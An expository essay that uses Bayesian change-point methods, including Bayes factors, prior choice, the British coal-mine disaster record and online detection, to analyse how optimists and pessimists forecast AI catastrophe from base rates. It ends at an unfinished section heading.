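# Bayesian change-point inference and the prior probability of a break in AI risk

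## Base rates, breaks and Bayes' rule

Statisticians use change-point inference to judge whether one process produced a whole record of events or whether a new process replaced it at some point. Much of the argument about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe has this form, though few of the people arguing put it that way. Optimists, who give an AI catastrophe a low probability, point out that earlier technologies did not destroy civilisation and conclude that AI probably will not either. Pessimists, who give it a high probability, answer that AI ends the conditions under which that record built up.

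The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, states the optimists' argument briefly. In 1946 a committee of atomic scientists founded by Einstein warned that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation, and they have not. In the 1960s people feared that automation would bring mass unemployment, but new industries grew up instead. Miron allows that this time could be different, "but we would bet against it". Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), gives a longer history. The first widespread public fear of this kind came just after the First World War, when statesmen and novelists expected the next war to destroy civilisation. Fears of radioactive "cobalt bombs", nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted mines, pollution and global warming followed. Landau-Taylor does not treat these failed predictions as proof, though. He grants that technology's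 destructive power grows over time, that we are surely closer to the danger than in 1918, and that each new prediction should be checked on its technical merits.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they propose that people treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, and that many of the limits on deployment lie outside the AI systems, so an AI would not remove those limits by improving its own design.

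By contrast, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It expects this process to end with models so capable that the sceptics' calculations about what AI cannot do become irrelevant. If that is right, a longer or more careful list of past technologies would not help forecast AI's effects.

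Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found the same split in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, for which 22 forecasters and experts debated one another for eight weeks. The median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

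### A machine and its bearing

A *base rate* is the frequency of an event in a set of past cases, used as a forecast. Suppose a workshop machine has broken down in about one month out of twelve for ten years. An owner who expects one bad month in the coming year is forecasting from a base rate. Then a bearing wears out, and the machine starts to break down in ten months out of twelve.

The ten good years form one *regime*, a period in which the process producing the events keeps the same parameters. The bad months after them form another. The *break*, or change point, is the moment the bearing fails. The *continuity hypothesis* is the claim that a single regime covers both the record and the forecast period, so the bearing is sound and will stay sound all year. The *break hypothesis* is the claim that the regime has already changed or will change within the forecast period, so the bearing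 has already failed or will fail before the year ends. Both claims need a stated window, because almost any bearing will fail if the window is long enough.

The *hazard* is the probability of a break in the next period, given that none has come since the last one. If a machine's bearing is still sound and has a 10% chance of failing in the next year, the hazard is 10% a year. People easily confuse this with the rate at which the machine itself breaks down. Similarly, the hazard of a break in the history of technology is the chance that its old regularities stop holding, which could happen without any catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts one major break in productivity growth in roughly three centuries and converts that to a hazard of 0.3% a year.

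Adams and MacKay (2007) give a standard formal version of these ideas in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. They divide a series of observations into stretches and assume that the observations within each stretch are drawn independently from one distribution with fixed parameters. At a change point, the parameters jump to new values. The hazard may be constant, or it may depend on how long the current stretch has lasted, as it does for a bearing that wears. One of their test cases is a record of coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962, and they mark the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 on its timeline. A break can also be a change for the better, as when a safety law ends a dangerous period.

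A process can change steadily without a break, though the AI debate repeatedly mistakes continuity for the absence of change. A machine whose breakdowns grow 2% more frequent every year remains in a single regime for as long as the 2% holds. The growth in destructive power that Palladium's essay concedes could be such a trend, with the same growth rate in 2026 as in 1918.

A change is a break if parameters estimated from the old record no longer apply, even if the change looks gradual. If a worn bearing doubled a machine's breakdown rate from one month in twelve to two, the owner might not notice for years, but forecasts based on the old rate would be wrong from the first day. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* says that sceptics tend to see change as gradual, while concerned experts anticipate more abrupt shifts. That may well be true of the two camps, but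 it is not quite the difference that matters for the inference. AI Futures Project, for example, expects very fast AI progress without any discontinuity. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from every earlier one, so gradual impacts do not establish continuity with past technologies. This seems logically right, though it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's separate argument about deployment.

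### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the rule for revising a probability in the light of data, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Write B for the break hypothesis, C for the continuity hypothesis and D for the data. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid D)}{P(C \mid D)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(D \mid B)}{P(D \mid C)}$$

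or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the Bayes factor. P(B) is the *break prior*, the probability that someone gives to the break hypothesis, over a stated window, before using the data in question. The *Bayes factor* is the last fraction, which measures how much more probable the data are if there has been a break than if there has not. Raftery (1996) defines it as the ratio of posterior to prior odds, which is the same equation rearranged.

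Suppose the workshop machine breaks down this month. The chance of that was 1 in 12 with a sound bearing and 10 in 12 with a worn one, so the breakdown has a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a worn bearing. An owner who fitted a new bearing last week might have thought there was a 1% chance it had already worn out. The prior odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. If the bearing had instead reached the end of its rated life, and the owner thought it equally likely to be worn or sound, the prior odds of 1 to 1 would become 10 to 1, a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

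Both owners reasoned correctly. They saw the same breakdown and gave it the same weight as evidence, but one should probably keep running the machine while the other should order a part. A month without a breakdown is also evidence. Its probability is 2 in 12 if the bearing is worn and 11 in 12 if it is sound, so the Bayes factor for a worn bearing is 2/11, or about 0.18.

| Break prior | Prior odds | Probability of a worn bearing after a breakdown | After a month without one |
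|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 9% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 53% | 2% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 91% | 15% |

Bayes' rule multiplies both owners' odds by the same number when they share evidence, so their odds remain a factor of 99 apart. Their probabilities can still converge if enough evidence accumulates. After breakdowns in two further months, the owner who began at 1% also reaches about 91%, by which time the other is close to certain.

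The table also shows what goes wrong when someone treats a Bayes factor as the posterior odds of a break. Kass and Raftery's *Bayes Factors* (1995) traces the quantity to work by Harold Jeffreys in 1935 and describes it as the posterior odds when the prior probability is one-half. So anyone who concludes from a Bayes factor of 10 that a break is ten times as likely as not has assumed a 50% prior probability of a break, perhaps without noticing.

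### What a base rate takes for granted

A forecast that allows for both hypotheses has two parts:

$$P(\text{event}) = P(C) \times \text{base rate} + P(B) \times \text{post-break rate}$$

The *post-break rate is* the frequency of the event once the new regime has begun, and both probabilities are the current ones, after whatever data the forecaster has used. A forecaster who reports only the base rate drops the second part, which is legitimate only if a break has no chance of happening or would leave the frequency of the event unchanged. Such a forecaster is making a rather strong assumption about breaks, even though the forecast can look neutral about them.

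In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that kill 10% of the population, he estimates a rate of about 0.2% a year and multiplies by 25 to get a chance of about 5% over the next 25 years. This calculation assumes that the process that has produced catastrophes since 1500 will stay the same over those 25 years.

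Suppose instead, with numbers invented for illustration, that there is a 10% chance the regime has already broken and the new rate is ten times the old one. Over 25 years the new rate implies a chance of about 40%, so the combined forecast rises from 5% to a little over 8%. If the probability of a break is 50%, the forecast rises to about 22%, even though the historical count is the same.

Forecasters who choose which years to count are also assuming which regime the next 25 years belong to. Steinhardt tested whether a single unchanging process could explain how catastrophes, defined more loosely to include smaller ones, were spread across the decades from 1500 to 1900. Neither of his two tests rejected that hypothesis. The twentieth century looks different. He finds nine famines large enough to count and five major wars in its first half, but only one of each in its second. A forecaster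 could therefore use the rate since 1500 or the much lower rate since about 1960.

Steinhardt has a good reply to the objection that the present is too unlike the past for base rates to be informative, which is that base rates help to show what is actually new. He argues that newness alone cannot raise a technology's risk far above the historical rate, because many new technologies have arrived and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. He thinks we should look for technologies that share features with things that have caused catastrophes, such as pathogens, invasive species and organised groups of humans. AI worries him because, like them, it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate.

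This improves the forecast, but it still assumes continuity, now between AI and whichever class of past cases someone chooses. His own figures for mammals show how much that choice can matter. The fossil record suggests about one extinction per species per million years, which would mean a loss of around 4% of mammals over 40,000 years. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread across the world, about 34% went extinct, with climate change contributing. A forecast from the earlier record would have been too low by a factor of about eight. The concerned group in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues built its case on the same kind of history, so the pessimists have a base rate too. They assume continuity between past meetings of unequal species and a future meeting of humans and AI.

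Miron's list of failed predictions has a similar problem. Four of his six examples are confident predictions that home computers, the internet or the iPhone would not amount to much, rather than predictions of doom. The people who made them wrongly expected the future to look like the past. As evidence about forecasts that assume continuity, those four examples count against his bet.

The quiet record alone cannot distinguish continuity from a break that has yet to happen. If AI will start a new regime some years from now, the world until then is the same as it would be under the continuity hypothesis. Every year in which nuclear weapons or factories failed to end civilisation is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, so the Bayes factor from those years is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A long record can still help someone judge how often breaks come, and so choose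 a sensible prior, but citing it again once the prior is fixed adds nothing.

People who disagree about AI may disagree about more than the break prior. They can share a prior and still disagree about the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a new AI breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, which amounts to giving such news a Bayes factor close to 1. A pessimist may well give it a larger one. People can also agree that a break is coming but disagree about the post-break rate, that is, how dangerous the world would be after the break.

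## Comparing continuity with a break on a finished record

The owner of the workshop machine knew both breakdown rates and so could calculate the Bayes factor in one line. For most records, nobody knows the rates, and the break hypothesis also leaves open when the break came. To compare the two hypotheses, a statistician first has to turn each into a model that gives the whole record a definite probability, by averaging the record's probability over all the values the hypothesis leaves open. That average is the *marginal likelihood*, and the Bayes factor is the break model's marginal likelihood divided by the continuity model's.

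The method below looks for a break in a complete record, so it uses all the counts at once instead of updating point by point. It gives no information about a break after the record ends.

### Two models of yearly counts

Suppose the record lists how many events happened each year. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the rate is λ events a year, the probability of exactly y events in a year is

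$$P(y \mid \lambda) = \frac{\lambda^{y} e^{-\lambda}}{y!}$$

Under continuity, the same unknown rate λ applies to every year, whereas under a break the rate changes once, after some year k.

For a stretch of n years with s events in total, the product of the yearly probabilities is λ^s e^(−nλ) divided by the factorials of the yearly counts. Those factorials are the same under both hypotheses and cancel in the Bayes factor, so we can drop them.

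The next ingredient is a prior distribution for the unknown rate. Statisticians usually choose a Gamma distribution, because it covers all positive rates and makes the averaging easy. Gamma(a, b) has mean a/b, and it affects the estimate roughly as a events in b years of earlier data would. Averaging the probability of the stretch over this prior gives

$$m(s,n) = \int_0^\infty \lambda^{s} e^{-n\lambda}\,\frac{b^{a}\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}}{\Gamma(a)}\,d\lambda = \frac{b^{a}}{\Gamma(a)}\,\frac{\Gamma(a+s)}{(b+n)^{a+s}}$$

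where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Fearnhead (2006), in *Exact and efficient Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint problems*, uses the same expression for each stretch between two breaks. With a Gamma(1,1) prior it shrinks to s!/(n+1)^(s+1), which anyone can evaluate on a pocket calculator that has factorials.

If the two rates have independent priors, the marginal likelihood under a break after year k is the product of two such terms, one for each stretch. Dividing by the single term for continuity gives the Bayes factor for that date:

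$$BF(k) = \frac{m(s_1,\,k)\; m(s_2,\,N-k)}{m(s_1+s_2,\,N)}$$

Here N is the length of the whole record, s₁ is the number of events up to year k and s₂ is the number after it.

### Ten events, then twenty-five

Take a record of twenty years, with 10 events in the first ten and 25 in the last ten. Suppose also that something outside the record, such as a change in the law, picks out the end of year 10 as the only date on which a break could have happened. With Gamma(1,1) priors on every rate,

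$$BF(10) = \frac{10!\,/\,11^{11} \times 25!\,/\,11^{26}}{35!\,/\,21^{36}} \approx 6.4$$

Someone who began with a 50% prior probability of a break would now give it a probability of about 86%. Many people would expect a higher figure when the rate has gone up two and a half times, but 35 events provide limited evidence.

Usually nobody knows the date in advance. A break must leave at least one year on each side, so the analyst has to spread the break hypothesis's probability over 19 possible dates. Koop and Potter (2004), in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-point Models*, treat the flat prior, which gives each date the same weight, as the uncontroversial choice for a single break. With this prior, the Bayes factor for a break at an unknown date is the average of the Bayes factors for the separate dates. Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026), in *Bagel*, use the same average but allow unequal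 weights, so an analyst can make recent dates more probable than old ones.

This average depends on how the events fall within each decade. Suppose there was one event in each of the first ten years, and then two and three in alternate years. The table gives some of the 19 results.

| Last year of the old regime | Bayes factor for that date | Probability of that date, if there was a break |
|---|---|---|
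| 5 | 1.2 | 4% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 9% |
| 9 | 4.1 | 13% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 20% |
| 11 | 4.5 | 14% |
| 12 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 15 | 0.7 | 2% |
| 18 | 0.4 | 1% |

The Bayes factor averaged over all 19 dates is about 1.7, which raises a 50% prior probability of a break to only 63%. The counts are the same as before, and the true date may well be year 10, but the break hypothesis no longer specifies that date, so a good fit there is weaker evidence for a break.

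An analyst can easily get 6.4 by mistake after noticing that the counts rise after year 10 and testing for a break there as if someone had named that date beforehand. The correct figure is 1.7 unless there was a reason, independent of the counts, to single out that year.

The right-hand column also shows how little a short record reveals about the date of a break. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla, 2025) measures this uncertainty with a credible set, built by adding dates from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. In this example, the 95% set contains 16 of the 19 dates.

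### Why the extra rate has a cost

A model with two rates can always fit a record at least as well as a model with one. In the example, the best-fitting single rate is 1.75 events a year, and the best-fitting pair is 1 and 2.5. The pair makes the record about 28 times as probable as the single rate. If the Bayes factor compared best fits, it would therefore never favour continuity, however steady the record.

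The Bayes factor compares the models' likelihoods averaged over the prior, not their best-fit likelihoods. The Gamma(1,1) prior puts only about 9% of its probability on rates between 2 and 3 a year, which fit the second decade well. The other 91% goes to rates that mostly fit that decade badly, which lowers the average. Averaging reduces the single-rate model's likelihood to about 13% of its best-fit value. It reduces the two-rate model's likelihood to 28% for the first decade and 11% for the second, or 3% overall. The two-rate model's advantage therefore falls from a factor of 28 to 6.4, and then to 1.7 when the prior is also spread over unknown break dates.

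The fraction that remains after the averaging is called the *Occam factor*, after Occam's razor, the rule that one should not assume more than one needs. It arises because a hypothesis compatible with many different records cannot make each of them highly probable, so the analyst does not have to add a separate penalty for complexity.

The factor is modest, though, so evidence for continuity builds up slowly. Suppose there had been exactly one event in each of the twenty years, which is as regular as a record can be. With the same priors and an unknown date, the Bayes factor for a break would be about 0.47, so the record would favour continuity by only about two to one. A longer record gives somewhat stronger evidence. In a simulation in *Objective Bayesian Analysis for Change Point Problems* (2017), 100 observations without a break favoured continuity by a factor of about 12. A break can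 produce far larger factors from a similar number of events, as the coal mine example below shows. An optimist who points to a quiet record is therefore citing fairly weak evidence that it contains no break, and whether a break will come later is a further question.

### When the prior on the new rate is too vague

An analyst who knows little about the post-break rate may want a prior that allows for almost anything. That choice can determine the result, even though it looks cautious. In the ten-and-25 example, with the break date still known, the old rate and the single rate keep their Gamma(1,1) priors, and the post-break rate has a Gamma prior with shape 1 and an adjustable mean.

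| Prior mean of the post-break rate (events a year) | Bayes factor for a break |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 |
| 2.5 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |

The Bayes factor in favor of a break peaks when the prior mean equals the rate that actually followed. Once the prior is vague enough, making its mean ten times larger makes the factor about ten times smaller, without limit. A prior with a mean of 1,000 puts most of its probability on rates of hundreds of events a year or more, which would make 25 events in a decade extremely unlikely. The factor then favors continuity, even though the record has not changed and the single rate fits it no better than before.

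Statisticians call this the *Jeffreys–Lindley effect*, after Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley. For any given record, a vague enough prior on the extra parameter makes the Bayes factor favor the simpler hypothesis. The stronger the evidence for a break, the vaguer the prior has to be. If there had been 50 events in the second decade instead of 25, the Bayes factor for a break would be about 160,000 with Gamma(1,1) priors, and the prior mean would have to exceed about 21 million events a year before the Bayes factor favored continuity.

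Statisticians have used priors of this kind on real data. Fearnhead reanalysed the coal-mining record with a prior that Yang and Kuo had used in 2001, Gamma(0.5, 10⁻⁷) on the weekly rate, which has a mean of five million disasters a week. He compared it with a prior whose mean was about 1.8 disasters a year. The choice of prior greatly changed the probabilities for the number of breaks but hardly changed their locations. He concluded that it was inappropriate to imitate a completely uninformative prior in this way.

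The vague prior barely affects the relative probabilities of the dates because it multiplies the Bayes factor for every date by nearly the same small number, which cancels when one date is compared with another. A vague prior is similarly safe on a parameter that both hypotheses share. Yang and colleagues point out that one can often use improper priors, which are so vague that they do not add up to one, for the parameters in force before a change, but that the prior on the change itself must be proper. Otherwise the probability of a change is not well defined.

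If people who expect AI to start a new regime say that anything could happen after the break, they come close to adopting the bottom row of the table. This makes the break hypothesis almost impossible to confirm, because any outcome is only one of the vast number it allowed. A pessimist would do better to commit to a range for the post-break rate, even a wide one.

### The British coal mines

For decades, statisticians have tested change-point methods on the British coal-mine record that Adams and MacKay used. It contains 191 explosions between 15 March 1851 and 22 March 1962. The mines averaged about 3.1 explosions a year up to the end of 1891 (127 in 41 years) and about 0.9 a year after that (64 in 71 years).

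Raftery and Akman published the classic Bayesian analysis in 1986. According to *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018), they attributed most of the decline to an abrupt fall between about 1887 and 1895. *A Bayesian Change Point Model To Detect Changes In Event Occurrence Rates* (Gupta and Baker, 2015) reproduces Raftery and Akman's formula for the Bayes factor, which averages over all break dates and uses very vague priors on the rates. Applied to the yearly counts, the formula gives a Bayes factor above 10¹³ in favour of a break.

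If all three Gamma priors became infinitely vague, the Bayes factor for a break would go to zero, because the break hypothesis has one more rate than continuity. The formula gives a finite answer only because it fixes a constant that the vague priors leave undetermined, so the result should be checked with ordinary priors. With Gamma(1,1) on each yearly rate and a flat prior over the 111 possible dates, the Bayes factor is about 3.7 trillion. Someone who gave a break a prior probability of one in a million would still end up nearly certain of it.

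The Bayes factor in this check also depends on the time unit used for the prior. Adams and MacKay also used a Gamma(1,1) prior on these data, but they counted by weeks, so their prior mean was one disaster a week, or 52 a year. Using that prior here would cut the Bayes factor to about a fifth. The evidence is strong enough that this makes no practical difference, but a factor of five would reverse the conclusion in the ten-and-25 example.

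The date of the break is less certain than its existence. *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2026) gives 1891 the highest probability of being the last year before the break, 0.234, and estimates the rates before and after it at 3.12 and 0.92 a year. The Gamma(1,1) calculation gives 1891 a probability of about 0.25, and its 95% credible set contains nine years, all between 1886 and 1896. This agrees well with Raftery and Akman.

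The 2026 analysis also gives a break a high prior probability, which a reader could easily miss. It places a flat prior on the year of the break, from 1851 to 1962, and treats 1962 as no break, so continuity starts with a probability of 1 in 112 and a break with more than 99%. The data here would overwhelm almost any prior, but with a short record, the same set-up could make a break look probable even if the counts had contributed almost nothing.

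None of this identifies the cause of the break. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) cites two explanations from Raftery and Akman: a sharp fall in labour productivity at the end of the 1880s, which may have reduced the opportunities for disaster, and the founding of the Miners' Federation in late 1889, which brought workers more protection. The Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 also falls within the credible set. The date of the break is uncertain by several years, so it cannot distinguish between explanations two years apart. The raw counts are also not adjusted for the size of the industry, as the 2018 paper notes, and a change in the number of men underground would change the count even if the work stayed equally dangerous.

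There may be more than one break. *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021) says that most studies find two, one between 1885 and 1895 and another around 1945. Because the second break is late, the prior needs some care. Koop and Potter show that the natural way to extend a flat prior to two breaks, giving equal weight to every date after the first break, implicitly puts more weight on a second break near the end of the record. They propose letting the second break fall after the record ends, which removes the bias and avoids fixing the number of breaks in the record in advance.

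For their own application, Gupta and Baker studied an increase in the rate of earthquakes within 25 kilometres of a well in Oklahoma. Their catalogue had no events there between 1974 and 2009. The Bayes factor for a break was about 10²⁷, far above the 1,000 they required to accept one. They dated the break to between late 2008 and early 2010 and estimated that the new rate was about 300 times the old. Researchers suspected that injecting wastewater underground had caused the earthquakes, but Gupta and Baker stress that the model does not identify causes and that the physical mechanism has to be established separately.

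### A shortcut and where it breaks down

Many models have no neat formula for the marginal likelihood. Analysts then often use the *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, which needs only the best fit:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = -2\ln \hat{L} + p \ln n$$

Here L̂ is the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better. The Bayes factor for a break is approximately exp[(BIC_continuity − BIC_break) / 2].

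For the ten-and-25 example with a known date, the best fit improves by a factor of 28, so −2 ln L̂ falls by 6.64. The penalty for the extra rate is ln 20, or 3.00. The difference is about 3.65, and exp(3.65/2) is 6.2, close to the exact 6.4. Much of the shortcut's appeal is that the analyst does not have to choose a prior for the rates, though it in effect assumes a prior worth about one observation. The right value of n is also not always obvious, and counting the 35 events instead of the 20 years would give 4.7.

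The calculation goes wrong when the date of the break is unknown. An analyst who searches for the best date but counts only the two rates as parameters still gets 6.2, while the exact answer is 1.7. For the coal mines, the same procedure gives about 150 trillion, roughly forty times the exact figure. Counting the date as a third parameter reduces the error but still gives 14 trillion for the mines, nearly four times the exact figure.

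The usual derivation of BIC assumes that the likelihood is smooth around its peak and that the peak narrows as data accumulate, so that four times as many observations halve the uncertainty about a rate. That narrowing is why the penalty for each ordinary parameter is half of ln n on the log scale. A break date doesn't fit these assumptions because the likelihood of a Poisson process jumps each time the proposed date passes an event. Siegmund, in *Model Selection in Change-Point Like Problems via a Modified Bayes Information Criterion*, gives this lack of differentiability as the reason the assumptions behind BIC do not apply. Loader (1992), in *A Log-Linear Model for a Poisson Process Change Point*, similarly notes that the standard large-sample theory for significance tests is not valid when testing whether a change point exists.

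The uncertainty about the date also shrinks at a different speed. Only observations near a break help to date it, so a record four times as long leaves about the same number of years in doubt. As a share of the record, that uncertainty falls to a quarter, whereas the uncertainty about a rate would fall only to a half. The penalty for the date is therefore about ln n, twice the penalty for an ordinary parameter.

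Nancy Zhang and David Siegmund published a modified criterion in 2007 that corrects for this. It applies a penalty of the full ln n for each date, and a penalty for each level of the series that depends on the length of its stretch. They derived it for measurements with normally distributed noise, and *Change-Point Model on Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes with Application in Copy Number Profiling* (Shen and Zhang, 2012) constructs a version for Poisson processes. Applying the same penalties to the coal-mine record gives a Bayes factor of about 2.8 trillion, against the exact 3.7 trillion. The correction is less accurate on the short invented record, where it gives about 0.6 and the exact answer is 1.7. That record has only twenty observations, so the exact sum has nineteen terms and there is little reason to use a shortcut.

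### A break or a steady decline

So far the only alternative to a break has been a constant rate. But continuity can also mean a steady trend, which the coal record does not obviously rule out. The 2015 paper on smoothing says that one cannot tell by eye whether the fall was abrupt or gradual, and that some statisticians have fitted smooth curves to the record while others have fitted sudden changes. *Approximate simulation-free Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint models with dependence within* (2010) accepts that changes in the industry probably caused abrupt shifts, but argues that analysts should also consider subtler changes in the rate.

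The simplest trend is a rate that falls by the same percentage every year. The best fit to the yearly counts from 1851 to 1962 is a fall of about 1.8% a year, which makes the record about 18 trillion times as probable as the best constant rate does. The best break, after 1891, makes the record about 90 times as probable as the trend does. But the break's date was chosen to fit the record, which gives it an advantage over the trend. With ordinary BIC penalties the ratio of 90 falls to about 8, and with the heavier penalty for the date it falls to a little under 2.

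So the trillions are almost entirely evidence against a constant rate. These counts only slightly favour a break over a steady decline, so someone with good reason to expect gradual improvement in mine safety could still reasonably believe in it. Similarly, showing that some measure of AI progress or danger has not stayed constant provides little evidence for a break unless the comparison includes the best steady trend.

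## Detecting a break as the data arrive

Each month, the owner of the workshop machine gets one more observation and has to decide whether to keep the machine running, order a part or go on watching, without waiting for a finished record. Adams and MacKay designed their method for this situation. It keeps a probability for every possible date of the last break and updates all of them with each new observation. Fearnhead and Liu reached the same idea independently in 2007, as Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) note in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*.

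The method works with the *run length*, the number of periods since the last break. Adams and MacKay assume that each regime's parameters are independent of those of earlier regimes, so data from before the last break carry no information about the present rate. If we knew the last break came seven months ago, we would forecast from the last seven months alone. Since we don't know when it came, the method makes a separate forecast for each possible run length and averages them.

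### The recursion

Write h for the hazard and x₁:ₜ for the observations up to time t. Each new observation calls for five steps.

1. For every run length r, calculate the probability of the new observation using only the data in that run. Call it πₜ(r).
2. Multiply the weight on each run length by πₜ(r), then split the product. A fraction 1 − h goes to run length r + 1, because the run has grown, and a fraction h goes to run length zero, because a break has ended it.
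3. Add up the new weights and divide each by the total, which turns them into probabilities.
4. Add the observation to the summary of each run.
5. Forecast the next observation by averaging the forecasts of all the runs, weighted by their new probabilities.

In symbols, the second step is

$$P(r_t=r+1,\;x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1}=r,\;x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t(r)\;(1-h)$$

$$P(r_t=0,\;x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r} P(r_{t-1}=r,\;x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t(r)\;h$$

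and the forecast in the fifth is

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r} \pi_{t+1}(r)\;P(r_t=r\mid x_{1:t})$$

These formulas use a constant hazard h, but h can also vary with the run length. Either way, its value has to come from outside the recursion.

For yearly counts with a Gamma(a, b) prior on the rate, the posterior after a run of n years with s events is Gamma(a + s, b + n), so two numbers summarize each run. The calculation also needs starting weights for the run lengths. If a new regime began just before the first observation, all the weight goes on run length zero. If the record begins partway through a regime, Adams and MacKay spread the weight over the run lengths that the hazard makes plausible.

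The method needs little computation at first, but each observation adds one more possible run length, so the work per observation grows in proportion to the length of the record and the total work grows with its square. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least probable run lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. The average work per observation then stays roughly proportional to the expected run length.

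Discarding dates that look improbable can remove some that later data would make probable. Yang and colleagues show this in a simulation with a break at observation 1,500. A program that kept only 50 candidates had already discarded some of the dates that looked probable by observation 2,000. Their method, Bagel, merges neighbouring dates that imply similar post-break parameters, so every date keeps some probability. In one set of simulations, again with 50 candidates, Bagel detected the break after 282 observations on average, the same as the exact calculation, while discarding took 306. The methods differed more in their stated uncertainty about the date. The 95% credible sets were wrong by about 57 percentage points after discarding and by 0.3 after merging.

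### Breakdowns in consecutive months

The workshop machine is easy to work through by hand because a breakdown is ten times as likely with a worn bearing (10/12 a month) as with a sound one (1/12). Suppose the bearing has just passed an inspection, the hazard is 1/100 a month, and the machine then breaks down every month.

Before the first breakdown, the old regime has a probability of 0.99 and a new one 0.01. The breakdown multiplies these by 1/12 and 10/12, giving 0.0825 and 0.0083. Dividing each by their total gives the old regime a probability of 0.908 and the new one 0.092.

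For the second month, the hazard first moves 1% of the probability to a run beginning that month. The old regime then has 89.9%, a run that began in the first month has 9.1%, and a run beginning in the second month has 1.0%. After the second breakdown these become 47%, 48% and 5%, so the odds that a break has occurred are about even.

| Breakdowns in a row | Probability of a break, hazard 1/100 | Probability of a break, hazard 1/10,000 |
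|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 53% | 1% |
| 3 | 92% | 10% |
| 4 | 99% | 53% |

If the hazard is 1/10,000 instead of 1/100, the odds of a break reach even after four breakdowns instead of two, because each breakdown multiplies the odds by ten.

The forecast changes with these probabilities. At the higher hazard, the chance of a breakdown in the coming month is 9% at the start, 16% after one breakdown and 48% after two. The owner doesn't have to declare a break to get a sensible forecast.

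The example is easy because the owner knows the new rate in advance. When the new rate is unknown, the probability of a new run's first observation depends only on the prior, and a surprising observation may be no evidence of a break. Suppose a run has lasted ten years with one event a year, and the prior is Gamma(1,1). A year with three events then has a probability of about 6.4% if the run continues and 6.25% if a new one has begun. The count is unusual for the old run, but it is no more probable under a new one.

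The difference persists when more data arrive. Hanks, Chaudhuri and Hanks (2026), in *Sufficiency Theorem and Closed-Form Posterior for a Windowed Change Point Detection Task*, give the likelihood ratio for a Poisson process whose rate went from λ₀ to λ₁ a time a ago, with n events since:

$$LR(a) = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{n} e^{-(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)a}$$

If the rate is known to be 1 event a year before a break and 2.5 after it, five events in two years favour a break by a factor of about 4.9. If both rates were unknown, with Gamma(1,1) priors, and those years had two and three events, the factor would be only about 1.07. This is why the twenty-year record of 10 events and then 25 would have given no early warning. At a hazard of 1/100 a year, the probability of at least one break is 17% before any data and only about 25% after all twenty years.

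### Rock strata and share prices

Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 measurements of nuclear magnetic response, taken as a drill went down a well. The average response shifts from one layer of rock to the next. They modelled the measurements as normally distributed around a level that jumps at each break, and assumed that breaks come 250 measurements apart on average. They report that the drops in run length correspond well with the visible jumps. The forecasts also become less certain just after a break, because the new run has little data.

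Besides the coal-mine record, they also used daily returns on the Dow Jones share index from July 1972 to June 1975. Here the average stays at zero and the volatility changes. They again assumed a mean gap of 250 observations, about one trading year. They marked three events on the timeline: the conviction of two Nixon campaign officials in January 1973, the start of the OPEC oil embargo that October, and Nixon's resignation in August 1974.

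These are demonstrations rather than tests, since Adams and MacKay did not score the results against known break dates. The assumed gap between breaks also implies about 16 breaks in the well data and three in the share prices before seeing any data. Finding a few breaks near famous events in three eventful years is therefore weaker evidence for the method than it may seem.

### How long detection takes

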